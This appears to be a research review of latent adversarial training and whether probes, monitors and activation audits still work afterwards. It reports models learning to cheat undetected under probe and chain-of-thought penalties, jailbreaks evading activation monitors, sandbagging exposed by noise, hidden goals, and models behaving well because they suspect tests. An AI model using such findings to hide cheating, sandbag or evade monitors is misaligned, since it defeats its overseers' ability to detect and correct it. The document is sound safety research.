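The difficulty of the honest solution explains some of the differences between these studies. A model that makes false claims can usually improve by admitting uncertainty, which it can already do, but it may be unable to solve a hard programming problem without cheating. Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by mixing in easier problems, which raised the share that the model could solve before training from 20% to 49%. Without a monitor, the share of runs that learned to cheat fell from 100% to 60%, and cheating began about 70 steps later. Runs with a monitor also cheated less.

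Their rewards show why. A correct or successfully cheating answer earns 3.5 points, including half a point for code that compiles. Suppose the penalty is 3 points and the monitor is right 90% of the time. A cheating answer then earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns 0.5 + 3p, minus 0.3 for false alarms. At p = 0.35, roughly the model's success rate when cheating usually took hold, this comes to 1.25, so honesty pays better. At p = 0.2 it comes to 0.8, and cheating pays just as well. An accurate monitor may therefore fail on hard problems and succeed on easy ones. LAT avoids this problem when the developer supplies the desired answer for every prompt, since the model does not have to discover it by trial and error.

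A probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that returned the right answer except in a random 10% or 30% of cases. These did at least as well as real probes and language-model judges of equal or higher accuracy. A real probe tends to miss the same kinds of answer every time, which a model can exploit, while random errors have no such pattern. In another task, writing biographies, a probe caught 68% of fabricated answers in an existing dataset but only about 30% of those the model produced as it learned to fabricate.

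The effect of passing gradients through the probe is less clear than the theory suggests. Wehner and Fritz passed gradients through their probe, yet its AUROC fell only from 0.974 to 0.942, and a fresh probe reached 0.973. They suggest that the scores of toxic and harmless text fell together and kept roughly the same order, so that a lower threshold would restore most of the accuracy. They trained for only one pass over 10,000 comments. Wong and colleagues passed no gradients through their probe, but it caught far fewer cheating answers after training. The two measures are not equivalent, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, but the comparison shows that blocking gradients does not by itself protect a probe.

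The share of the reward that depends on the probe may be more informative. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold and the method of applying it. As the probe's share of the reward grew, cheating became rarer and drift became more negative, meaning lower probe scores, although the correlation with drift was weak (−0.24). At the strongest setting, with a penalty that rose gradually with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers, such as a function that returned its input. In the collapsed runs that had trained against a probe, drift averaged −0.62.

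The *Atlas* also found that larger penalties reduced cheating, but reported no such drawback. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model that can easily be honest doesn't need another way to avoid triggering the probe. LAT uses no probe, so the result from these experiments that applies to it is the drift that appears without a penalty.

The evidence on refitting the probe during training is contradictory. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that continual refitting improved behaviour where a fixed probe had failed. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodic refitting made little difference to how often their models became honest. The results may differ because refitting only helps if the new examples include the model's current form of misbehaviour. A probe refitted on general examples of deception would still miss hardcoding that the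 model no longer represents as deceptive.

Wong and colleagues' probe for cheating supports this explanation. They fitted it on answers from three runs and then repeated those runs with the same random seeds, so the problems were the same and came in the same order. The probe prevented cheating, and the activations did not drift. The drift of −0.32 appeared only in runs with new seeds, where training went slightly differently. Matching runs this closely is impractical for a large developer, which would have to complete each training run once to build the monitor and then repeat it.

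## What probes and other readers find after latent adversarial training

Few researchers have studied the internals of LAT-trained models, and most of those who did focused on how the models represent harmful requests. Nobody appears to have published the simplest test of monitoring, fitting a probe before LAT and scoring it on the same text afterwards. The existing measurements are indirect and give mixed results.

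### Refusal in a LAT-trained Llama-2

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: Meta's original release, one fine-tuned with embedding perturbations, and one fine-tuned with untargeted LAT at layer 4, the layer that had worked best for Casper and colleagues. Refusal in chat models normally depends on a single direction. Abbas and colleagues expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions, so that removing one would no longer switch it off.

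They gave each model 100 harmful instructions and 100 harmless ones, such as a request for three tips on staying healthy. At layer 14 of 32, they recorded the activation h at the last token of each prompt and computed a refusal direction:

r = average of h over harmful prompts − average of h over harmless prompts

They also paired the prompts, subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's in each pair, and applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the differences. SVD finds the direction that accounts for the most variation, then the one that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The table gives the share of the variation that the first two directions account for.

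| Model | First component | Second component | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

After LAT, two directions account for about three quarters of the variation in the representation, up from about half. The paper therefore calls the new encoding more concentrated, although LAT was expected to scatter the representation. The encoding could also be called more distributed, because the second direction matters four times as much as before. Both descriptions are correct, because LAT replaced one prominent direction and a long tail of minor ones with two prominent directions and a shorter tail.

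The hidden-layer perturbations probably caused the second component to grow, since the model trained with embedding perturbations was also fine-tuned and its second component did not grow. But this compares one trained model with another, and the study had no model fine-tuned on the same data without an adversary.

### What these shares mean for a probe

The SVD shares measure how closely the differences between paired harmful and harmless prompts line up with one another. They don't show whether a probe can still distinguish the two kinds of prompt, which is what an auditor would like to know. Suppose half the pairs differed by (3, 0) and the other half by (−3, 0). One component would explain all the variation, but the average difference would be zero, so a probe built from that average couldn't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

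Abbas and colleagues also plotted the activations at layers 1, 2, 8 and 20 with principal component analysis, which shows the two directions in which activations vary most. In these plots, harmful and harmless prompts looked less separable in the LAT model than in the other two. A probe could still separate them, because it uses the labels, which principal component analysis ignores. For example, each activation might consist of three numbers, where the first two range from −10 to 10 depending on the topic and length of the prompt, and the third is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The plot would show harmful and harmless prompts mixed together, but a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) and constant −0.5 would classify every prompt correctly.

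The harmful instructions came from AdvBench, a collection of requests for dangerous or illegal help, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The two collections also differ in topic and style, so a direction that separates them may partly reflect those differences. The second component that appeared after LAT may partly reflect them too. Abbas and colleagues say they are uncertain what the directions mean.

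### Removing the refusal direction

The researchers then removed the refusal direction from every layer and token position and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. They also transferred directions between models. The figures are refusal rates in per cent, so a low number means the removal worked.

| Direction removed | Original model | Embedding perturbations | LAT |
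|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 20.4 | 38.1 | 16.9 |
| The original model's | 20.4 | 24.0 | 25.8 |
| The LAT model's | 10.8 | 13.7 | 16.9 |

Of the three models, the LAT model refused least often when its own direction was removed. The paper describes this as notably worse than the original model, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7–20.1% for LAT and 16.9–23.9% for the original), so the gap could be due to chance. The model with embedding perturbations clearly refused more often than both.

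In the rows for transferred directions, with the same direction removed from all three models, the LAT model refused most often, though only slightly more often than the model with embedding perturbations. The LAT model was weak in the first row because the direction computed from its activations suppressed refusal better than the original model's direction. This was true in all three models, including the two that had never undergone LAT.

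This matters for monitoring because an auditor can also use the vector r as a probe, taking r as the weights, choosing a constant, and flagging any prompt with a high score. If LAT produces a vector that captures refusal more accurately, a fresh probe might work better on a LAT-trained model than on the original. The original model's vector also kept much of its effect after LAT. Llama-2-chat ordinarily refuses almost all such requests, but removing that vector from the LAT model lowered its refusal rate to 25.8%. A tool made before LAT could therefore still act on the model's representation of refusal. The representation also stayed at the same layer, since removing a direction worked best at layer 14 in all three models.

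However, the old vector was less effective on the LAT model than the new one, which implies some drift. A vector's effect on behaviour is also an imperfect guide to its accuracy as a detector, because pushing activations far enough along a direction can stop a model refusing even if harmful and harmless prompts have overlapping scores on it. Abbas and colleagues did not measure any probe's accuracy with either vector.

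The early layers also changed in unexplained ways. Removing the refusal direction from the LAT model at layers 2 to 4 often produced invalid responses instead of refusals or compliance. The adversary had acted at layer 4, so layers 2 and 3 come before the perturbation. Training can change earlier layers too, but that doesn't explain why these became so fragile. An auditor would have the least reason to trust a monitor attached this early in the network.

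A broader limitation is that the Llama-2 results concern refusal, a behaviour developers want. Training rewarded the LAT model for refusing, so its clear representation of refusal is unsurprising. The results don't show what happens to the representation of a behaviour that LAT tries to suppress, such as a backdoor or a deceptive habit.

### A variant that trains against a missing refusal signal

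Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, replaced LAT's search with a fixed procedure. They averaged the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, as Abbas and colleagues did, and kept the entries that differed most consistently across pairs. During training, they subtracted this vector from the activations of harmful prompts and still required the model to refuse.

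The adversary therefore subtracts roughly the signal that a simple harmfulness probe would detect. A model could adapt by strengthening that signal until the subtraction no longer cancels it, which would help the probe. It could also come to rely on other evidence of harm elsewhere in the activations. The old probe might then still flag harm, but it would no longer measure the evidence the model uses.

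Yi and colleagues plotted Llama-3-8B's hidden states before and after the training. Beforehand, jailbreaks made the hidden states for harmful requests look much like those for harmless ones. Afterwards, the two were easier to tell apart. This is the most direct published sign that a form of LAT can make disguised harmful requests more visible inside a model, although it comes from plots, not a detector's score.

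The same training also shifted harmless requests that only sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. These had clustered with ordinary harmless requests, but after training they fell between the harmless and harmful ones. A harmfulness monitor on the trained model might therefore catch more disguised attacks but also raise more false alarms.

The model's own refusals show this drawback. Llama-3-8B refused 10.0% of 130 such requests before training and 52.3% afterwards. In the same test, it refused 37.2% after untargeted LAT and 44.6% after targeted LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues found almost no unnecessary refusals in their LAT-trained Llama-3, but they used a different set of requests.

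Yi and colleagues came closest to a probe test by fitting linear classifiers to hidden states. In four models, the classifiers distinguished harmless requests that sound harmful from ordinary ones with nearly 90% accuracy at each layer. A newly trained probe can evidently detect some safety-related distinctions in models of this kind. But there is no matching figure from before the adversarial training, so the result doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell, and the classifiers weren't trained to detect misbehaviour.

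The system also uses the classifiers to correct activations at run time, which creates a problem for monitoring. When a classifier labels a request as one that only sounds harmful, the system shifts the activation until the classifier labels it harmless. On Mistral-7B, this correction cut unnecessary refusals from 83.1% to 45.0% but raised the success rate of one kind of jailbreak from 10.7% to 26.4%. Any monitor placed after the correction receives edited activations, so a developer who uses both should attach the monitor before the correction.

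### Jailbreaks that get past both the model and the monitor

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2026) reports that jailbreaks that succeeded against a LAT-trained model also tended to escape some internal monitors, although the jailbreaks had not been optimized to do so. The monitors were fitted on the defended model, so outdated probes don't explain the result.

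Monitors could catch a smaller share of successful attacks after LAT even if LAT did not damage them, because LAT may have stopped the attacks that were easy to catch. Suppose 40 of 100 jailbreaks succeed against the original model, and a monitor catches 36 of them, or 90%. LAT then trains the model to refuse requests it internally represents as harmful, which blocks the 36 that the monitor would have caught. The monitor misses the remaining four, so its success rate drops to zero.

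The monitor is unchanged in this example. It misses four harmful replies both before and after LAT, while the total number of harmful replies falls from 40 to four. The share of successful attacks it catches therefore drops from 90% to zero. Anyone who reported only that share would wrongly conclude that the monitor had become much worse, and would miss the improvement in safety.

Bailey and colleagues suggest one explanation: a defended model must recognize harm internally before it can refuse, and inputs that fool this implicit detector may also fool external ones. They developed the idea for circuit breakers, a different defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful inputs, and saw a similar pattern with LAT.

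Two measurements could distinguish damage to the monitor from selection. The first is the share of all attempts that produce undetected harmful replies, which stays at 4% in the example and would rise if the monitor had deteriorated. The second is the monitor's score on identical text passed through the original and LAT-trained models, as in the experiments on probe rewards. A lower score in the trained model would mean that the activations had changed.

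Selection alone would still be a problem for a developer who relies on refusal and monitoring as two independent defences. If refusal fails on 10% of attacks and a monitor misses 10%, then 1% of attacks get through undetected if the failures are independent, but 10% do if both fail on the same attacks. A monitor that reads the same signal the model uses to refuse adds little protection, even if it looks accurate on ordinary harmful requests.

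### Training a model to stay readable

One response to unreliable monitors is to train the model so that a given monitor keeps working. Bailey and colleagues took LAT as their inspiration for a method that they call Obfuscated Adversarial Training (OAT). It first fits a monitor D to distinguish harmful from benign activations, and then freezes it. An adversary looks for changes to the prompt's embeddings that make D misread harmful activations as benign. Training then updates the model's weights, leaving D alone, until D gives the right answer on those inputs. In the notation used for LAT, this is roughly

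min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(D(h(x + δ)), harmful) ]

where x is a harmful prompt, δ is the adversary's change to it, h gives the model's activations, and the loss L is high when D fails to flag them. The adversary spoils the monitor's reading instead of the model's output, and training restores that reading.

OAT also reverses the incentive of a probe penalty. It punishes missed alarms, so a model gains nothing by hiding harmful content from D.

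The lie-detecting probe from earlier, with weights (2, −1) and constant −1, can stand in for D to show how this works and where it falls short. Suppose a harmful request produces the activation (2, 1), which scores 2. An adversary moves it to (2, 4), which scores −1, so the probe doesn't flag it. Training might double the first number, so that the attacked activation becomes (4, 4), which scores 3 and is flagged. This makes the monitor harder to fool, but an adversary that can push the second number to 8 still brings the score back to −1.

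After Bailey and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with OAT to protect a linear probe, defeating the probe took 64 times as much computation, about ten hours on one GPU instead of ten minutes. Even then, the model gave harmful replies in only 35% of cases, compared with 95% before the training, but the probe caught none of them.

OAT has another weakness that doesn't show up in its loss. The model may learn to raise the first number whenever a request is harmful, even if no later layer uses that number. The probe would then read a label that the model has learned to produce, which might be a poor predictor of what the model is about to do. So a developer would still want a held-out monitor.

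A 2026 case study examined two Llama 3.2 models trained this way, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each came with six frozen harmfulness probes at different layers and a low-rank adapter containing the changes to the model's weights. The adapters wrote into the residual stream in directions closely aligned with the probes. In the larger model, the overlap was more than 30 times that of a random adapter of the same size.

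These directions contributed to detection. The probes' scores fell when the researcher deleted the part of each adapter that pointed along the probes. Under the mildest evasion attempts, the share of replies they flagged dropped from 22% to about 10% in the smaller model and from 62% to about 53% in the larger one.

The protection failed under heavier attack. Jailbreaks that didn't target the probes produced harmful replies, and the probes flagged every one. When the attack also targeted the probes and had the largest budget in the study, the probes flagged none of 60 replies from either model, although the replies were about as harmful as before. The probe-aligned signal was still present but far too weak to offset the changes that the attack caused elsewhere.

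In the study, both models mostly refused ordinary harmful requests, yet the probes flagged 95% of cases in one model and all of them in the other. An alarm therefore indicated a harmful request rather than misbehavior by the model. The evidence is limited because the study trained only one adapter for each model and used the same 20 harmful prompts throughout. It also had no comparison model fine-tuned without OAT, so strong alignment with a probe might partly come from something other than OAT.

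### Readability after other kinds of hardening

Experiments on related methods show that making a model harder to manipulate can either help or hinder the people reading it.

The best-controlled of these studies used embedding perturbations. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training copies of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. One copy was trained normally and six with perturbations of various strengths, all on the same billion tokens in the same order. Elimadi then fitted new sparse autoencoders of identical design to the normal copy and the most robust one.

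The autoencoder reconstructed the robust model's activations slightly better than the normal model's, with an error of 1.129 compared with 1.160. On sentences where the model has to work out which of two people received something, the robust model had 1,196 features active at the important words, compared with 1,612 in the normal model, so an auditor would have about a quarter fewer to inspect.

Whether the robust model's computation was simpler than the normal model's depended on how much of it an auditor wanted to explain. Elimadi searched for the smallest set of connections between each model's components that could reproduce its behaviour on this task. The robust model needed more connections than the normal one to recover 70% of the effect (1,000 compared with 512), but far fewer to recover 95% (2,000 compared with 16,000).

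This is encouraging for monitors fitted after adversarial training, at least in a small model with perturbations at the embeddings. Elimadi did not test whether an autoencoder fitted to the normal model would work on the robust one, so the result does not cover monitors fitted before the training. The task was also harmless grammar, so there was no suppressed behaviour to find.

*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) found the opposite after hardening models against steering by compressing their internal representations into fewer dimensions. Linear probes fitted to the altered Llama-2-7B and Gemma-1.1-7B separated harmful from benign prompts less accurately than probes fitted to the originals. The paper counts this as an advantage because an attacker has more trouble steering a concept that the model no longer encodes along a clear line, but the same change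 hurts developers who rely on linear probes.

LAT does not necessarily work this way. In the Llama-2 experiment, the refusal direction became more potent. But the compressed models show that making a model resistant to steering can also make it harder to read, so a developer can't assume that a model which withstands perturbations is easy to monitor.

Old probes sometimes still work after a model is retrained. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that its probe for harmful intent needed no refitting on versions of Llama-3.1 fine-tuned to get around their safety training. Other probes have drifted badly under ordinary reinforcement learning. Because outcomes vary this much, results from other training methods are a poor basis for predicting what LAT does to a particular probe.

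### The missing experiment

A direct test would need a model with a known bad behaviour, such as a planted backdoor whose trigger the researchers know. They would fit several probes for the behaviour at different layers, then train three copies of the model. One would undergo LAT, one would receive the same training without perturbations, and one would receive random perturbations of the same size. Elimadi's matched copies are a good template for this step, though each condition would need several runs because two runs of the same method can drift by different amounts.

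It would also help to train one copy with a probe penalty strong enough to cause known damage. If the tests missed that damage, a reassuring result for LAT would mean little.

The researchers would then give every copy the same text, including the trigger followed by the bad reply, because a model successfully trained with LAT would rarely write that reply itself. They would score the old probes both at their original thresholds and by AUROC, then train new probes on each copy.

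*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* provides a template for that last step. After training models on continually refitted probes, it fitted new probes to the finished models and found their AUROC comparable to that of probes on the original models. Its results also show why the text should be held fixed. One trained model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. A probe that did not flag this reply would be correct, but that would not show whether it could still detect real instructions.

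Finally, the researchers would have to test whether the bad behaviour had survived, first by trying the trigger and then by briefly fine-tuning the model in the way that restored supposedly unlearned knowledge. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a probe that detected nothing had missed the behaviour or the behaviour was gone.

| Old probe | Fresh probe | Does the behaviour return? | Most likely explanation |
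|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Yes | LAT suppressed the behaviour and left it readable |
| Fails | Works | Yes | The representation drifted, and refitting repairs the monitor |
| Fails | Fails | Yes | The behaviour survives in a form that these probes can't read |
| Fails | Fails | No | LAT probably removed it |

The outcome in the third row would justify the worry about LAT only if it appeared more often in models trained with LAT than in the copies trained without an adversary. Even then, a nonlinear probe or a probe on another layer might recover the signal.

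Researchers could run part of this test now. The models Che and colleagues released include versions trained to forget hazardous biology with RMU alone and with RMU plus LAT. Comparing these two versions with each other would give a first estimate of what LAT adds to RMU's effect. However, it is easier to build a probe for knowledge of biology than for deception, because the auditor knows what to look for and can write as many labelled examples as the probe needs.

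## Audits that disturb activations

An auditor who disturbs a model's activations only has to recognize bad behaviour when it appears, whereas someone fitting a probe needs labelled examples of it. This kind of audit can therefore find problems that nobody has described in advance. But a LAT-trained model might pass the audit only because its training included similar disturbances.

### Noise and deliberate underperformance

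Adding random noise to a model rarely makes it better at a task, so if its score rises, something was probably holding the score down. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) builds an audit on this idea. The audit adds noise to the model's weights, which changes its activations.

They give the model the same test at about 100 noise levels and repeat this with five sets of random numbers. Then they compute an improvement ratio,

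φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any noise level. Because m is the best of many attempts, even an honest model usually gets a ratio slightly above 1.

| Model and test | φ, honest | φ, underperforming |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
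| DeepSeek-7B, school mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

In the first three rows, a prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. DeepSeek-7B was "password-locked", so it hid its ability unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large was given a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well, but no instruction to underperform. It answered only 66.6% of 30 problems correctly. Two noisy versions of it answered all 30 correctly, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the incentive.

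A simple classifier given only φ distinguished honest from underperforming models with 96% accuracy, including models it had not trained on. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small replication on Qwen2.5-1.5B, found the effect with some sets of random numbers but not others.

The audit works only if noise disrupts the underperformance at a lower level than it disrupts the ability. Suppose underperformance breaks down at a noise level of 0.003 and arithmetic at 0.005. The score rises between those levels, and the auditor notices. If the underperformance lasted until 0.006, the arithmetic would fail first and the score would never rise. Tice and colleagues expect the audit to be weaker on harder tasks, such as programming, where the ability may be more fragile.

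### Fuzzing a model for its secrets

Fuzzing uses similar noise to make a model reveal something it would normally withhold. In February 2025, one researcher tried it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding noise to the activations at layer 7 of 28. The researcher gave the model worked examples of multiple-choice sums in which a small square always marked the right option, then a final question in which the square marked a wrong one. Qwen usually chose the marked option and, when asked why, usually didn't mention the square. With noise, it mentioned the square more often and was also more likely to tell a four-year-old that Santa Claus is fictional.

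Fuzzing did much worse on a password-locked mathematics model. On 32 problems, noise did not improve performance when the model always output its most likely next token. When the model sampled its answers at random, even the best of 100 noise vectors helped only a little. In a separate experiment, a guided search for influential perturbations did better, finding a vector that raised a password-locked model's score from 3% to 23%.

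In another test, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, then fuzzed it and asked about its odd habits. It revealed the goal in about 0.7% of replies, compared with 0.1–0.2% without noise. The researchers had adversarially trained the model not to reveal the goal, and one of them considers this the main reason not to conclude too much from the weak result. That training may have made the audit less effective, which is similar to the worry about LAT. But the test didn't include a model with the same goal and no such training, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

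Noise can also cause false alarms. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added noise to the activations of several open-weight models and found that harmful outputs rose by up to 27%. More extensive safety fine-tuning gave no extra protection, while step-by-step reasoning remained largely intact. A model that becomes harmful under noise may therefore have fragile refusals rather than a hidden disposition.

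### Steering a model away from suspecting a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarks that a scenario looks like a test. If it behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, its results overstate how well it would behave in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to check this by steering.

The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of opposing prompts, such as one introducing a real scenario and another a fictional one. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction at every token.

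The main test had 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Claude mentioned being tested in over 80% of cases and never took the misaligned action. Steering against any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. Steering against some of them also made the model misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Steering against ten random features of the same size caused no misbehaviour, so general damage probably didn't cause the increase. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

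Steering produced one or a few misaligned actions in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and none in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that Claude's good behaviour depends partly on recognizing tests, though it noted that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. The researchers had tuned the steering strength by hand and discarded garbled replies.

Anthropic has continued to use such audits. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that steering this later model made it somewhat more willing to assist misuse and follow harmful system prompts, with limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggested that the model might recognize misuse partly by recognizing tests. If so, steering removes a cue that would also help the model in real use, and the audit makes the model look worse than it is. Mowshowitz also reports that steering reduced the model's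 stated awareness of being tested more than its unstated awareness, so a steered model may still suspect a test.

Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places its analysis of the model's internals in a section on whether the alignment assessment is reliable. If training had made a model resistant to steering, this analysis would be a less reliable check on the assessment.

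### How closely LAT resembles each audit

LAT overlaps least with the noise audit for underperformance. Random noise is much weaker than an adversary's perturbation of the same size, and Tice and colleagues add it to the weights rather than the activations. More importantly, LAT teaches a model to keep giving the answers its developer supplies, so it would make underperformance harder to disrupt only if those answers were poor, for instance because a model that was already underperforming had generated them.

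Fuzzing is closer to LAT because it disturbs the same activations. Shahani and Scheutz found that ordinary safety training did not protect refusals from noise, whereas LAT trains refusals under worse disturbances. A model trained with LAT should therefore look better than others in a fuzzing audit for harmful replies, and this could be true even if some other trigger still causes harmful replies.

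Steering is the audit most similar to LAT, since both push activations in a chosen direction and look for misbehaviour. If a model refuses harmful requests partly because they look like tests, a LAT adversary could find and use a direction that makes them look less like tests. Training would then teach the model to refuse even when requests don't look like tests.

Such results are hard to interpret. In one experiment, steering caused more misbehaviour in an earlier training snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in the final version. Anthropic infers that the later training improved the model in ways that don't depend on test awareness. But the result would be the same if training had merely made good behaviour harder to disturb and left an untested trigger in place. The published results don't suggest that this happened to Claude, but an auditor comparing a model before and after LAT would have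 to rule it out.

### Why a pass can still be correct

If the bad behaviour is gone, an audit that finds nothing is correct, even if it closely resembles the training. A model that behaves well whether or not it represents a situation as a test is what the developer wants. The same is true of a model whose later layers have learned to ignore a backdoor flag.

Casper and colleagues ultimately want models to be robust to unforeseen inputs, and they use latent perturbations to stand in for the internal effects of those inputs. An audit that applies more latent perturbations only tests resistance to this stand-in, so its result matters only so far as it predicts what the model does with real inputs.

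In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) argued for using latent attacks in testing as well as training. Developers will always miss some failures because they can't try every input. He wants to reduce the number of missed failures and estimate how many remain. He proposes testing models under excessive stress by perturbing their activations and briefly fine-tuning the models, much as engineers often design a building to bear several times its maximum expected load. A model that withstands this should also withstand prompts that nobody has thought of.

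Che and colleagues found that, across their 65 models with suppressed biology knowledge, latent attacks recovered more knowledge from models that were also more vulnerable to prompt-based attacks. Results from attacks on activations and weights also improved a forecast of the worst prompt-based attack. With four predictors, the correlation between forecast and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The relationships were weaker for the secret attack from the UK AI Security Institute. For that attack, the researchers single out pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text, rather than latent attacks, as still predictive.

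Only eight of the 65 models had undergone LAT, so the correlation mostly describes models that weren't trained against latent attacks. It could be weaker among models that were. Casper's two aims conflict here, because a developer who uses latent attacks to reduce failures can't use the same attacks to estimate how many remain.

Some invented numbers show how LAT can make a model safer while making the audit less useful. Suppose an ordinary model has a 30% chance of a hidden flaw, and the audit misses 40% of flaws but never fails a sound model. After a pass, the chance of a flaw falls to

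(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 15%

Suppose LAT reduces the initial chance of a flaw to 10%, but the audit misses 95% of the flaws that remain. A pass lowers the chance only from 10% to 9.5%. The LAT-trained model is still the safer of the two, but passing the audit is almost no evidence that it is safe. If LAT had removed no flaws, the chance after a pass would be 29%, but a developer who assumed the audit worked as well as before would estimate 15%.

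### Disturbances that training did not include

An auditor can look for flaws that survived training by using disturbances unlike those in training, most simply by making them larger. In the earlier toy network, a trigger sets a backdoor flag to 1, and LAT's adversary can raise the flag by at most 0.6. If training moves the threshold to 0.7, an audit with the same limit finds nothing, although the trigger still works. An audit that adds 0.8 exposes the backdoor. If training instead moves the threshold to 1.2, the trigger no longer works, and the 0.8 audit correctly finds nothing. But an audit that adds 1.5 would wrongly report a backdoor in this harmless model, so larger disturbances are not always more informative.

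The auditor can also change where and how the disturbance acts. Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary perturbs only the prompt tokens, at four layers, and fits a new perturbation to each example. Anthropic steered at every token, including the reply's, with one direction for all scenarios. Training against the first kind of perturbation may not protect a model from the second. When Abbas and colleagues removed a single direction from a LAT-trained Llama-2, the model still lost most of its refusals, so LAT evidently doesn't make a model immune to every audit that perturbs activations. However, an auditor might find it harder to uncover a bad behaviour than to remove a good one.

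Noise may have another drawback if a model can detect it. *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* (2026) reports this ability and cites earlier work in which models sometimes correctly answered questions about steering. In principle, LAT could teach a model to behave well when its activations look disturbed. This would lower the loss under attack, but the ordinary prompts in training would not test whether a trigger still works when activations are undisturbed. Nobody appears to have shown that LAT produces such a rule, but more tests with obvious disturbances would be a poor way to detect it.

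Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it changes the weights and leaves the activations undisturbed when the model runs. It also differs from anything LAT's adversary does. In the unlearning experiments, fine-tuning recovered about as much knowledge from models trained with LAT as from those trained without it. If a model withstands latent attacks but a few steps of fine-tuning on unrelated or harmless text restore the bad behaviour, the latent audit missed it. Fine-tuning on examples of the bad behaviour is less conclusive, since the model might be learning it for the first time.

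Models with a known flaw provide the clearest test because researchers know what the audit should find. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) offers three families of open models trained to keep secrets, along with methods for extracting those secrets. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes models that Hua and his colleagues trained to act differently when evaluated. Researchers could apply LAT to such models at several strengths and use the known trigger or question to check which ones still have the flaw. They could then count how often noise or steering reveals it. Comparing these results with those from copies trained on the same data without an adversary would show whether LAT had lowered the detection rate.

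No published study appears to have done this. Che and colleagues come closest, because they used LAT-style perturbations to attack models trained with and without LAT. But they compare unlearning methods mainly by the most effective attack on each, and fine-tuning attacks were especially effective. Researchers could still use their models for a narrower test of whether adding LAT to RMU reduces the knowledge that latent attacks recover more than the knowledge that fine-tuning recovers. If it does, latent attacks understate how much knowledge remains in the LAT-trained models.

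## Rules proposed for training on internal signals, and where latent adversarial training falls

Because there are so few direct tests, a developer considering LAT has to rely on more general rules. Researchers have proposed several for training on a model's activations or written reasoning. They had probes and text monitors in mind, so applying the rules to LAT is an inference. How they apply to LAT also depends on which audit the developer wants to protect.

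### Never train on the detector

Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) turns this objection into a prohibition. A model produces an output X by some method M, and a developer can examine M with a technique T. Mowshowitz would let developers train only on X, because they use T to find out that a model is misbehaving.

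He was responding to an OpenAI study of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A monitor that read this reasoning was good at catching models cheating on coding tasks. OpenAI then penalized reasoning the monitor flagged. This helped at first, but with more training the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. OpenAI recommended against strong pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models.

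The prohibition also covers indirect pressure. For example, a monitor may reveal a bug in a training task that lets models cheat, and the developer may then fix it. The loss contains no monitor score, but the developer has fixed only the bugs that the monitor could find, so training may favour cheating that the monitor misses. OpenAI raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it. Mowshowitz includes in the prohibition any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model.

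Taken literally, the rule permits LAT, because LAT's loss is computed only from outputs. But a developer who audits models by steering them or attacking their activations uses a technique much like the one LAT's adversary applies at every training step. The strict rule would therefore forbid that developer from using LAT but allow it for a developer who relies on probes.

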